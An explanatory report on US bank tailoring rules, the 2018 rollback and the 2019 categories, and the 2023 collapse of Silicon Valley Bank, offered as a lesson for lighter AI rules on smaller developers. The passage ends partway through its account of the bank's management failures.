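# Bank regulatory tailoring and the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank: what they teach about lighter rules for smaller AI developers

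## How do bank safety rules work, and why do they depend on a bank's size?

Bank regulatory tailoring is the practice of fitting the strictness of a bank's safety rules to its size and risk. In the United States, the term usually refers to a 2018 law and the 2019 regulations from the Federal Reserve (the central bank, or "the Fed") and other agencies, which together relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks. One of those banks was Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology firms and their investors. Its parent company held a little over $200 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and was in the lightest of the four categories that the 2019 rules created. In March 2023, a run by depositors brought the bank down within two days. The government feared that the run would spread to other banks, so it protected every depositor, including those with balances above the federal insurance limit.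 Officials and economists have argued since then about how much the lighter rules contributed to the failure.

### A bank with $100 million

A bank borrows from depositors, who can ask for their money back at any time, and uses that money to make loans and buy bonds that are repaid over years. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets: $10 million in cash, $50 million in ten-year government bonds and $40 million in loans to local businesses. Depositors supplied $90 million of the total. The other $10 million is the bank's capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors do. If borrowers default on $3 million of loans, capital drops to $7 million and depositors lose nothing.

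Bonds can do similar damage without any default. Suppose the bank bought its bonds when they paid 2% a year, and market interest rates then rose to 4%. Buyers won't pay full price for a 2% bond when a new one pays 4%. The price of a ten-year bond falls to about $84 for every $100 of face value, so the bank's $50 million of bonds would now sell for about $42 million. The $8 million loss is unrealised because the bank still holds the bonds. If it can hold them for all ten years, the government will repay the whole $50 million and the loss will disappear. If it has to sell today, it loses $8 million of its $10 million in capital.

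Whether the bank can wait depends on its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay out cash when customers want it. The bank can cover the first $10 million of withdrawals from its cash without a loss. After that it must sell bonds, and each sale turns part of the unrealised loss into a real one. The table shows the bank's position as prices fall and customers then withdraw $52 million.

| $ million, at market prices | At the start | After bond prices fall | After $52 million of withdrawals |
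|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bonds | 50 | 42 | 0 |
| Loans | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Deposits owed | 90 | 90 | 38 |
| Capital left | 10 | 2 | 2 |

At the end the bank has $40 million of loans and owes $38 million. Loans to local businesses are hard to sell quickly. If more depositors leave and the bank has to sell the loans at 90 cents on the dollar, it raises $36 million, and the last depositors in line are $2 million short.

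Customers whose deposits are fully insured have little reason to join a bank run. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, covers deposits up to $250,000 per customer, so a household with $20,000 can ignore rumours about its bank. A company that keeps $1 million in the bank for its payroll has $750,000 uninsured. If it suspects that the bonds are worth only $42 million, its safest choice is to withdraw its money before others do. When enough companies do this, they cause the forced sales they feared. A bank with mostly insured deposits can often carry an unrealised loss for years, while one that depends on large company balances may fail within a week.

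Outsiders may also find the loss hard to see, because the bank picks a label for its bonds that determines where the loss appears in its accounts. Bonds labeled "available for sale" go on the balance sheet at market price, here $42 million. Bonds labeled "held to maturity" stay at roughly what the bank paid, $50 million, and the market price appears only in a note. The reasoning is that a bank that doesn't intend to sell need not care what a buyer would pay. The label also commits the bank to keeping these bonds, since if it sells some early, it must generally mark the rest down to market price.

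Even a loss on available-for-sale bonds need not reduce the capital that regulators count. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research office, explains in *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) that all but the largest banks could opt out of including such losses. Whichever label its bonds carried, the invented bank could therefore report $10 million of regulatory capital when selling the bonds would leave it with $2 million.

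### What the rules require

Capital rules set a minimum for the owners' cushion, mostly as a share of the bank's assets weighted by risk. The weights are based on the risk of default, and US government bonds have a weight of zero, so the invented bank's $50 million of bonds adds nothing to its risk-weighted requirement. To pay dividends and bonuses freely, a bank also needs a buffer of 2.5% of its weighted assets on top of the minimum.

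Liquidity rules deal with the queue. The best known is the liquidity coverage ratio, which US regulators adopted in 2014 in a rule that GovInfo, the federal government's document service, publishes:

**Liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ total net cash outflow over 30 days of stress**

A bank under the full rule must keep the ratio at 100% or more. High-quality liquid assets are cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly at a predictable price, mainly government bonds. Assets that are harder to sell earn only partial credit. The outflow is an estimate. The international standard behind the US rule, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, assumes 30 days of trouble both at the bank and across the market, in which some depositors withdraw their money and other lenders lend less.

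Suppose the formula puts the invented bank's outflow at $40 million. At current prices the bank has $52 million in cash and government bonds, so its ratio is 52 ÷ 40, or 130%, and it passes. If it had put half of the bond money into long-term loans, it would have $31 million in liquid assets and a ratio of about 78%, and it would need another $9 million in liquid assets to pass. The ratio does not measure solvency, so the bank passes even though its capital has shrunk to $2 million. The ratio also does not protect against a run much larger than the formula assumes.

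Stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and whether it would still have enough capital afterwards. The Fed runs some of them and banks run others. The harshest scenario for 2017 combined a severe global recession with trouble in corporate lending and commercial property. Resolution plans, or "living wills", set out how a failing bank could go through bankruptcy without a government rescue or wider damage. Some have run to tens of thousands of pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (December 2017), and regulators found all of the first eleven inadequate. In June 2026, the FDIC proposed cutting the planning it requires of big banks, according to *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026).

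### Who writes the rules and who checks

Regulation is the written rules, while supervision means examining a particular bank and pressing its managers to fix what the examiners find. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* compares examiners to referees, who watch the game without playing and issue warnings that can escalate. It explains that both are needed because "no set of rules can anticipate every possible risk". The invented bank, for example, could meet its required capital and liquidity ratios even though an examiner who looked at its bonds and its list of depositors could see that it was heading for trouble.

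Three federal agencies supervise banks alongside the states. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency oversees banks with a national charter. The Fed oversees the companies that own banks, as well as state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, as Silicon Valley Bank had. The FDIC oversees the other state-chartered banks and insures deposits at nearly all banks.

Within the Fed, the Board of Governors in Washington writes the regulations and twelve regional Reserve Banks supervise banks, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Supervision and Regulation*. The Board may delegate many of its functions to the Reserve Banks, but the Federal Reserve Act forbids it to delegate supervisory policymaking. So the people who examined Silicon Valley Bank worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and applied policy set in Washington.

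The Fed treats banks with less than $10 billion in assets as community banks, those between $10 billion and $100 billion as regional banks and those above $100 billion as large banks, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Federal Reserve 101* (2025). In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced that she would reorganize supervision into five regions, each with one leader. The Fed also plans to raise the asset thresholds at which tougher standards begin, according to Berry's *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026).

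### The $50 billion line

Banks had to meet general safety rules, such as capital requirements, long before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The liquidity coverage ratio, Fed-run stress tests and living wills came out of the crisis, as parts of a tougher regime for big banks. Governments had rescued several large firms because they feared that a collapse would harm everyone else, and economists worried that the rescues would lead creditors to stop watching the risks such firms took. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 165 of the Act required the Fed to impose enhanced prudential standards, a set of extra safety rules, on every bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with $50 billion or more in assets.

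The standards included Fed-run stress tests and yearly capital plans, resolution plans, stricter liquidity rules, limits on exposure to any single counterparty, and a requirement to have a chief risk officer. About 30 US companies were subject to most of them. In mid-2017 these ranged from JPMorgan Chase, with $2.6 trillion in assets, to CIT Group, with $50 billion. The Fed varied the requirements within that range. For example, banks between $50 billion and $250 billion mostly faced a milder version of the liquidity coverage ratio. But only Congress could raise the Act's $50 billion threshold for stress tests, capital planning, liquidity or risk management.

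Few people defended the exact figure. Barney Frank, the congressman the Act is named after, was among those who wanted a higher threshold or a different method. The Congressional Research Service compared the banks above and just below the line and found no natural break, because each bank was only a little bigger than the next. Regulators also score banks on their importance to the world financial system, using size, complexity and links to other firms, and they class a bank as globally important if it scores above 130. Half the banks in the comparison scored under 15. Capital One, with $334 billion in assets, scored 20, while State Street, roughly $100 billion smaller, scored 148 because it holds securities and processes payments for much of the financial industry.

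### Why have tiers at all?

Sorting banks by size is an old practice. The National Banking Act of 1864 generally required $100,000 of starting capital, and $200,000 in cities of more than 50,000 people. The modern case for sorting them this way begins with the cost of compliance. *Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021) gives the example of a bank with 20 staff that must hire another accountant to comply with a new rule. The burden is heavy for that bank but negligible for one with whole departments of accountants. The US had more than 5,000 banks at the end of 2020, and the median one held about $300 million. A rule can easily be worth its cost for the largest banks but not for the smallest.

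The other main argument is proportionality, the idea that a rule meant to protect the financial system should apply to banks whose failure would hurt that system. Total assets are a rough guide to that harm, but they are easy to measure, hard to dispute, and tend to go along with complexity and trading in riskier instruments. A test with several criteria might fit better, but it would give banks more ways to structure themselves to avoid the rule.

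The cost of hiring an extra accountant is a good reason to spare a 20-person bank from a rule, but a poor reason to spare a $200 billion bank, which already has compliance staff. The case for lighter rules on mid-sized banks therefore rests almost entirely on the claim that they pose less danger to others. Supporters of the 2018 law argued that banks with under $250 billion in assets were less likely to endanger the financial system, or would endanger it less. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank casts doubt on that claim. The Congressional Research Service observed that the danger in 2023 arguably came from contagion, the fear that runs would spread to other banks, and not from the bank's direct ties to other firms. When a mid-sized bank fails, frightened depositors can pull their money out of other banks as quickly as they would after a giant bank failed.

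The most obvious objection to tiers is that lighter rules may let more banks fail. Of the 507 US banks that failed from 2008 through 2014, 438 had less than $1 billion in assets, but that proves little because most banks are small. The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s is better evidence that many small failures can be costly in total. More than 1,000 mostly small lenders failed, and by one estimate taxpayers lost about $124 billion.

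Size thresholds also change how banks behave. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets may turn away good loans to avoid the duties that begin at $10 billion, or it may buy a rival and grow far enough past the threshold to make the new costs worth bearing. Labonte and Perkins counted 160 banks within 5% below a regulatory threshold at the end of 2020 and 128 within 5% above one. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede. There are fewer banks at larger sizes, so some of that gap would exist without any rules.

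*Liquidity Regulations, Bank Lending, and Fire-Sale Risk* (Roberts, Sarkar and Shachar, 2018) compares banks under the liquidity coverage ratio with mid-sized banks outside it, from 2013 to 2017. The covered banks cut their lending by an estimated $3.54 trillion relative to the exempt ones, but they also posed less risk of fire sales, in which one bank's hurried selling pushes down the price of what other banks hold. Net of the forgone lending, the estimated benefit was more than $50 billion. Covered banks with less than $250 billion in assets accounted for under 7% of it, which looks like a good argument for exempting them.

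But lending moved to the exempt banks, and fire-sale risk across the banking system did not fall. The 7% measures only the damage that spreads through forced sales, and excludes the effects of depositors at one bank panicking because another has failed.

Legislators have drawn similar lines in their rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, by placing lighter duties on smaller developers. The usual reasons are that paperwork weighs most on a small company and that a small company's failure should do less harm. These laws are too new to have much of a record, but American banking has a long one. Congress drew a line in 2010 and moved it in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which was on the lighter side of the new line, collapsed in 2023, and official reviewers then tried to work out whether the change was to blame.

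## What did the 2018 law and the 2019 rules change for mid-sized banks?

The 2018 law raised the threshold at which enhanced prudential standards apply automatically from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. It exempted banks with less than $100 billion from almost all of these standards. For banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, it ended most of the automatic requirements and let the Fed decide which ones to bring back. In October 2019, the Fed and the other agencies kept some of the rules, eased others, and dropped the liquidity coverage ratio and the living will requirement for most banks in that range. Regulators therefore chose much of what people call the 2018 rollback.

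### Section 401

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act became law on 24 May 2018. Supporters said it would relieve banks of needless costs and help the economy grow. Opponents said it gave up important protections for the benefit of large, profitable banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)* (2018).

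Section 401 of the 2018 law mostly makes small edits to section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which sets stricter Fed standards for large banks. In *Public Law 115–174* (2018), the US Congress raised the asset threshold for those standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. It also changed "may" to "shall", so the Fed is now required, rather than just allowed, to differentiate among banks according to their size and risk. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets were exempt from the day the law passed, and the higher threshold took effect for all other banks 18 months later, in November 2019.

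Congress gave the Fed a new power over mid-sized banks. The Fed may apply any standard in section 165 to a bank with $100 billion or more in assets, or to a class of such banks, if it finds the standard appropriate either to reduce risks to the financial system or to promote the bank's own safety and soundness. It must also consider the bank's capital structure, riskiness, complexity, financial activities and size. These conditions are not hard to meet. The general purpose of section 165, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, is to limit risks to the country's financial stability, but the new power lets the Fed act on a mid-sized bank without showing that its failure would hurt anyone else.

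Before 2018, a $150 billion bank had to follow the standards unless the Federal Reserve eased them. Afterwards, it was exempt from most of them unless the Fed gave reasons for applying them. The Fed's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure described this new position as discretion to "rebut the statutory presumption".

Congress still requires the Fed to run "periodic" stress tests on banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, and publicly traded bank holding companies with $50 billion or more to have a risk committee on their boards. It also treated any globally important bank as having at least $250 billion, so State Street stayed under the strictest rules. Congress stated that section 401 does not limit the agencies' ordinary power to act against unsafe practices at any bank they supervise.

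Six weeks after the law passed, the Fed announced that it would no longer require bank holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets to submit capital plans or living wills, meet the milder liquidity coverage ratio, or take Fed-run stress tests (*Statement regarding the impact of the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act*, 2018). It reasoned that such banks mostly do traditional lending, rely on fairly stable funding, and are more like smaller regional banks than banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank's parent was one of the companies released from these requirements. Examiners could still review these banks' capital planning and risk management in the ordinary way.

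### Four categories and five measures

Three linked rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets took effect at the end of 2019. The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) covers stress tests, risk management and banks' internal liquidity tests. A joint rule by the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC (2019) covers capital and the liquidity coverage ratio. The third, by the Federal Reserve and FDIC, covers resolution plans. All three sort banks into the same four categories.

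| Category | Which US banks are in it | Liquidity coverage ratio | Fed-run stress test | Resolution plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Globally important banks | Full | Every year | Every two years |
| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Full | Every year | Every three years |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | 85% version, or full if wholesale funding is $75 billion or more | Every year | Every three years |
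| IV | $100 billion in assets and none of the above | None, or a 70% version if wholesale funding is $50 billion or more | Every two years | None |

For Categories II to IV, five measures decide where a bank goes, and reaching a single threshold is enough to move it up. Fed staff explained the choice of measures to the governors at the public meeting of 10 October 2019, which the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2019) records:

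- **Size** is total assets. A bigger bank has more customers and trading partners who would suffer if it failed, and it is harder to manage.
- **Cross-border activity** is the sum of what a bank owes to people abroad and what they owe to it. It makes a failed bank harder to wind up.
- **Short-term wholesale funding** is money that a bank borrows for short periods, mainly from financial firms and other large lenders rather than from households. These lenders can leave quickly, so the measure is a warning of runs.
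- **Nonbank assets** belong to the parts of the group that aren't banks, such as a securities dealer. They bring a wider range of risks.
- **Off-balance-sheet exposure** covers promises such as credit lines that customers have not yet used. In a crisis, customers may use them all at once and drain the bank's cash.

A bank with $180 billion in assets, $20 billion in cross-border activity, $40 billion in short-term wholesale funding, and little in nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure is in Category IV and has no liquidity coverage ratio to meet. If its wholesale funding grows to $55 billion, it stays in Category IV but must meet 70% of the ratio's full requirement. At $80 billion, it moves to Category III and must meet the full requirement, even if its total assets have not grown. If its cross-border activity reached $80 billion instead, it would be in Category II with banks several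 times its size.

The agencies also considered a single score for each bank, based on the method that identifies globally important banks. Most commenters preferred the separate measures, which they found simpler and easier to follow. Some objected to the emphasis on total assets and wanted to use risk-weighted assets instead. The Federal Reserve refused because risk weights were not meant to measure how hard a bank is to run or how much its distress would disrupt markets. It added that the correlation between banks' total assets and their trading assets was over 90% from 2005 to early 2018.

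That correlation supports using size as a stand-in for complexity, but a simple bank can still be fragile. None of the five measures would show how much a bank stood to lose on its bonds if interest rates rose, or whether most of its depositors worked in one industry and might all need their money at once.

### Before and after for a mid-sized bank

Under the old rules, the strictest capital and liquidity requirements applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure on their balance sheets. The 2018 debate mostly ignored the second threshold. The 2019 rules replaced it with the $75 billion measure of cross-border activity. A mid-sized bank with $10 billion of foreign exposure, as Silicon Valley Bank had from mid-2020, therefore got much more relief than an otherwise identical bank with $5 billion. The table shows both cases.

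| For a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion | Before the changes | Category IV after 2019 | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Milder version; full if foreign exposure was $10 billion or more | None; 70% version if short-term wholesale funding is $50 billion or more | Agencies |
| Stable funding ratio | Proposed in 2016, not yet in force | None; 70% version on the same condition | Agencies |
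| Internal liquidity stress tests | Every month | Every quarter | Fed |
| Fed-run stress test | Every year | Every two years | Congress allowed a longer cycle; the Fed chose two years |
| Bank's own capital stress test | Twice a year | None | Congress ended the automatic duty |
| Unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds | Bank could leave them out of regulatory capital; had to count them if foreign exposure was $10 billion or more | Bank can leave them out | Agencies |
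| Resolution plan for the holding company | Every year on paper, every two years or more in practice | None | Congress ended the automatic duty; the agencies did not restore it |

The reduced versions of the liquidity coverage ratio multiply its denominator, the expected outflow, by 0.85 or 0.70. The invented bank failed the full test because it had $31 million in liquid assets against an expected outflow of $40 million. The 85% version requires $34 million, so the bank is still $3 million short. The 70% version requires $28 million, so the bank passes. Most mid-sized banks had less than $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding, so they no longer had to meet the ratio or publish it.

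The stable funding ratio covers a longer period, comparing a bank's assets with the funding likely to stay for a year. The agencies proposed it in 2016 but had not finished it when they wrote the 2019 rules, so the mid-sized banks that avoided it had never been subject to it.

The main liquidity requirement left for Category IV banks was the internal stress test. Each bank must estimate its cash needs under stress overnight and over 30 days, 90 days and a year, and must hold enough liquid assets to cover the 30-day estimate. This test is similar to the liquidity coverage ratio, and the main difference is who chooses the assumptions. Regulators set the outflow rates for the ratio, so two banks with the same deposits get the same result. In the internal test, each bank models its own outflows, and depositors and investors do not see the result in a standard form they can compare across banks.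 Category IV banks must also report their liquidity data to the Fed every month.

Capital rules changed less. Category IV banks still had to meet the ordinary minimum ratios, hold a buffer above them and submit a yearly capital plan. The Fed uses its stress test to set the size of each bank's buffer, so with a two-year test cycle it recalculates the buffer only every second year. The Fed's *Amendments to Capital Planning and Stress Testing Requirements* later adjusted the capital planning rules to match the categories. A separate FDIC rule, which the 2018 law did not change, still required large insured banks to explain how the agency could wind them up.

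### What Congress required and what regulators chose

At the October 2019 meeting Richard Clarida, then the Fed's vice chair, asked staff which parts of the package the law required. Mary Watkins, a Fed lawyer, answered that the law had raised the minimum threshold from $50 billion in assets to at least $100 billion and had given the Board discretion over banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Lael Brainard, another governor, pointed out that the package also relaxed rules for banks between $250 billion and $700 billion. Watkins replied that those changes came from tailoring work the Fed had done before the law.

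The 2018 law therefore explains only part of what happened. It required the Fed to release banks below $100 billion and to consider a bank's risk when setting standards. It also ended the automatic requirement that mid-sized banks run their own capital stress tests and write resolution plans, though the Fed could reimpose such requirements. It did not require regulators to drop the liquidity coverage ratio for mid-sized banks, replace the foreign exposure test, or ease anything for banks above $250 billion.

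Lawyers and lobbyists disagreed about how much discretion the law gave the Federal Reserve. Some commenters said the law did not require any change for banks above $100 billion in assets. Others argued that Congress had meant to free banks below $250 billion from most of the standards, and that the Fed could not impose any on a bank whose only risk factor was its size. A few wanted the Fed to decide case by case. The Fed answered that the law let it apply standards to a class of banks and listed size among the factors to consider. It thought a bank with only one risk factor should face a weaker form of the standards.

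The Fed used its discretion both to keep rules and to loosen them. Internal liquidity tests and buffers would no longer have applied automatically to a $200 billion bank, but the Fed chose to keep them. It also kept Category IV, which some banks wanted abolished. Even so, Category IV requirements were much lighter than the 2017 rules. Fed staff told the governors that the package would be "significantly reducing regulatory requirements" for these banks.

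### How a growing bank changes category

A bank doesn't enter Category IV on the day its assets pass $100 billion. The agencies use the average of its last four quarters, so that a brief jump in deposits does not bring in a whole new set of rules. Suppose a bank grows by $10 billion every quarter:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets, $ billion | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
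| Average of last four quarters, $ billion | – | – | – | 95 | 105 |

The bank reaches $100 billion in the third quarter and enters Category IV in the fifth, when it has $120 billion. A faster-growing bank would be even larger by the time its average assets reached the threshold.

After a bank enters the category, each duty has its own phase-in period, which adds a second delay. According to the Federal Reserve, for a bank whose average crossed $100 billion in 2021, as Silicon Valley Bank's did, the first capital plan was due in April 2022, the liquidity tests and buffer applied from the third quarter of 2022, and the first Fed-run stress test would have come in 2024. For the reduced liquidity coverage ratio, a bank whose average short-term wholesale funding passed $50 billion in December 2022 had until the fourth quarter of 2023 to comply.

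This gradualness follows from Section 165, which requires the Fed, as far as possible, to prevent small changes in a bank's circumstances from causing "sharp, discontinuous changes" in its rules. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, asked staff about such cliff effects at the 2019 meeting. Alyssa O'Connor, a Fed lawyer, replied that the framework was meant to encourage banks to reduce their risk and that banks might well gather just below the thresholds. She said the four-quarter average gives a more accurate picture of a bank over time.

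Bowman, then a governor, asked how the Fed would handle a bank with $97 billion. Michael Gibson, the Fed's head of supervision, said the average gave banks plenty of notice. Examiners would ask a bank how it was preparing if it planned to grow past the threshold, but not if it said it planned to stay below. Preparation therefore depends on the bank's own growth forecast, and a bank that takes in deposits much faster than it expected could reach the threshold with little done.

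### What the agencies expected to release

Fed staff told the governors that the package would lower capital requirements for Category III and IV banks by about 0.6% of their risk-weighted assets, or $600 million for a bank with $100 billion of such assets. They expected total liquidity requirements to fall by about 2% across all banks with more than $100 billion in assets. They also expected compliance costs to fall, but did not estimate by how much.

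*Statement by Governor Lael Brainard* (Brainard, 2019) gives figures for particular groups of banks, and they look much larger. Domestic banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, which together hold $1.9 trillion, would lose a liquidity coverage requirement of $167 billion, or nearly 9% of their assets. For domestic banks with $250 billion to $700 billion, the requirement would fall by $34 billion, or 15%. Brainard put the cut in capital requirements for domestic and foreign banks in this larger size range at $9 billion.

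Both sets of numbers can be right. The staff's 2% is spread over every bank above $100 billion, including the largest, whose requirements hardly changed and which hold most of the country's banking assets. It also covers total liquidity requirements, and mid-sized banks still had to hold liquid assets to pass their internal tests. Brainard counted only the liquidity coverage ratio, and only at the banks that lost it. The staff's figure is the better guide to how much weaker the rules became across the whole system, while hers is more useful for a single $200 billion bank. Neither figure shows how many bonds banks would actually sell, since a bank that held more than the minimum anyway might change nothing.

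Fed staff gave reasons for each cut. Mark Handzlik of the supervision division said that the banks that would no longer have to meet the liquidity ratio had traditional balance sheets and were "largely funded by stable deposits", so their internal tests and buffers were enough. When Powell asked how supervisors would manage risk between stress tests two years apart, Richard Naylor said that examiners would still review each bank's capital planning every year. The staff also said that living wills from this group had never contained a deficiency or shortcoming that needed fixing, and that the domestic banks had simpler legal structures.

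Handzlik's reason is the most important, and it describes banks as a group. The rules then excused each bank based on its category, and short-term wholesale funding was the only separate check on whether its money was likely to stay. A bank with unusual depositors would be treated the same as a lender with a million small savers, at least until its wholesale funding reached $50 billion.

### The vote and the dissent

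The governors approved the tailoring rules by four votes to one. Powell, Clarida, Bowman and Randal Quarles, then the vice chair for supervision, voted yes. Brainard voted against both the tailoring rules and the resolution plan rule.

Brainard supported some tailoring, including relief for community banks, and had voted for the changes that the law mandated. In Brainard (2018), *Statement on Proposals to Modify Enhanced Prudential Standards for Large Banking Organizations*, she wrote that she had hoped to support a revision for simple domestic banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, but that the proposals went further than the law. A year later she made the same objection to the final rules.

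Her main argument in 2019 was that in the 2007–2009 crisis, even large banks with simple businesses usually ran short of cash first, and the trouble then spread. Two domestic banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets came under such strain that stronger banks had to take them over. Another, with roughly $300 billion, failed because it lacked liquid resources. She thought the biggest banks had become less likely to buy a large failing rival, so the insurance fund could face a heavy loss.

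Brainard also defended the liquidity coverage ratio. It already varied with a bank's size and business model, and she thought it cost banks relatively little to comply with. She considered internal buffers a poor substitute because outsiders could not check them as easily. She also objected to the timing, since banks were profitable and credit was plentiful late in a long expansion, and the post-crisis rules had not yet been through a full economic cycle.

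Quarles (2019), in *Opening Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Randal K. Quarles*, had described the aim as tying rules more closely to risk in a way that "does not compromise the strong resiliency gains" made since the crisis. At the vote he mainly argued that the effect would be small, with reductions of a few tenths of a percentage point in capital and a couple of percentage points in liquidity, and none for the globally important banks. On living wills, he argued that banks' structures change slowly once simplified, and that the Fed could ask for more information at any time. Bowman said the rules were sensible for banks that do less risky, more traditional business. Powell called them "an appropriate middle ground" and said he was confident the financial system would stay resilient.

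This reasonably answered the charge that the package weakened the system as a whole, but it did not answer Brainard's point about mid-sized banks. Bowman and Powell spoke after her, and neither discussed the two mid-sized banks that had needed rescuing in the crisis or explained why the next one would be different. The majority's strongest evidence was an average over all large banks, but the cuts fell mostly on the smallest of them.

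## How did Silicon Valley Bank fail?

Silicon Valley Bank took in deposits from technology companies, invested much of the money in long-dated bonds, and lost heavily on paper when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the loss on its largest group of bonds was about equal to the bank's equity. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. Official reviewers agree that the bank's managers handled these risks badly, but they disagree about whether social media sped up the run.

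### Start-up money and long-dated bonds

Silicon Valley Bank opened in 1983 and had about $18 million in assets at the end of that year. It served technology and life sciences companies, especially young ones that relied on venture capital, the money of investors who buy stakes in start-ups. By October 2022, nearly half of all US technology and life sciences companies with venture funding were its customers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Fed's 2023 review.

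A start-up that raises $20 million from investors deposits it all at once, then spends it over a year or two on salaries and rent. The bank's deposits therefore held up only while investors kept funding new rounds. Investors did so freely in 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were close to zero. The assets of the bank's parent grew by 271% from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, while the banking industry grew by 29%.

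Silicon Valley Bank's lending did not keep pace with its deposits, so it put most of the new money into bonds. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, reports that deposits rose from $103 billion in 2020 to $191 billion in 2021. The bank's securities grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021, and $98 billion of the 2021 total was classified as held-to-maturity. Most were mortgage-backed securities from government agencies, which pay out as people repay their home loans. Their default risk is very low, but many would take ten years or more to mature.

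By the end of 2022 the parent looked quite unlike other large banks. The comparison group in the table is US banks with more than $100 billion in assets, without the very largest:

| End of 2022, % | Silicon Valley Bank's parent | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured deposits as a share of all deposits | 94 | 41 |
| Securities as a share of assets | 55 | 25 |
| Loans as a share of assets | 35 | 58 |
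| Held-to-maturity bonds as a share of securities | 78 | 42 |
| Main capital ratio (common equity to risk-weighted assets) | 12 | 10 |

Only the capital ratio looks reassuring. It was high partly because the rules weight assets by their risk of default, which was low for the bank's bonds.

### A loss as large as the bank's equity

The Fed raised interest rates from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. Securities made up 55% of the $212 billion in assets held by the bank's parent company, or about $117 billion, and 78% of those, about $91 billion, were held to maturity. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage its price falls when the market rate for such bonds rises by one percentage point. The held-to-maturity bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each one-point rise would cut their value by about 6.2%, or $5.6 billion. A rise of about two and three-quarter points was enough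 to produce a loss equal to the bank's $15.5 billion of equity.

Market rates rose above what Silicon Valley Bank's bonds paid, which reduced the bonds' value. In its 2022 annual report, the bank's parent company put the unrealised loss on its held-to-maturity bonds at about $15 billion.

| End of 2022 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Held-to-maturity bonds at cost | about 91 |
| The same bonds at market price | about 76 |
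| Unrealised loss | about 15 |
| The bank's total equity | 15.5 |
| Equity left after deducting the whole loss | about 0.5 |

The bond figures are the parent's and the equity is the bank's, but the difference is small because the bank held $209 billion of the group's $212 billion in assets. The last line is slightly too pessimistic, since a bank that sells at a loss can usually save some tax. It also omits the gain that a bank paying its depositors little or nothing makes when rates rise, because borrowing the same money elsewhere would cost much more. That gain lasts only as long as the depositors stay. Silicon Valley Bank might have survived if its depositors had stayed, but a forced sale would have left it with almost no equity.

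The bank did not have to deduct the loss from its capital because it could record bonds classed as held to maturity at cost, and regulators started from the bank's accounts when measuring capital. It had far fewer available-for-sale bonds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2*, the bank's capital did not stand out from its peers' even after subtracting losses on the available-for-sale bonds, partly because it had classed most of its securities as held to maturity.

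The held-to-maturity label also made it harder for the bank to raise cash. Selling even some of those bonds would generally have required it to recognize the whole $15 billion loss in its accounts. The only bonds it could sell without doing so were its available-for-sale bonds, a smaller group.

The loss was public, and a few outsiders acted on it. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, increased their bets against the bank's parent company from April 2022. But on 1 March 2023, twelve stock analysts rated the shares a "buy", eleven a "hold" and only one a "sell". The rating agency Moody's had last changed its rating of the company in 2007. Most professionals seem to have assumed, as the bank's managers did, that the depositors would stay.

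### What the managers got wrong

A bank can protect itself against rising interest rates with hedges, usually contracts that pay out when rates go up. Silicon Valley Bank removed its hedges while rates were rising. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review concluded that managers were trying to protect short-term profits and left the bank exposed to rising rates.

The bank's parent company had exceeded its own limits for long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with the breach by changing the assumptions about the duration of deposits in the model that measured this risk, which the reviewers called "counterintuitive".

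The invented bank from earlier shows why such assumptions matter. When rates rise by two points, its bonds lose $8 million. If it pays nothing on its $90 million of deposits, they now save it about $1.8 million a year compared with borrowing at the new rate. If the bank assumes that customers will stay for one year, its measured loss is $6.2 million. If it assumes four years, the saving rises to about $7.2 million and the measured loss falls to $0.8 million, though the bonds and customers are the same.

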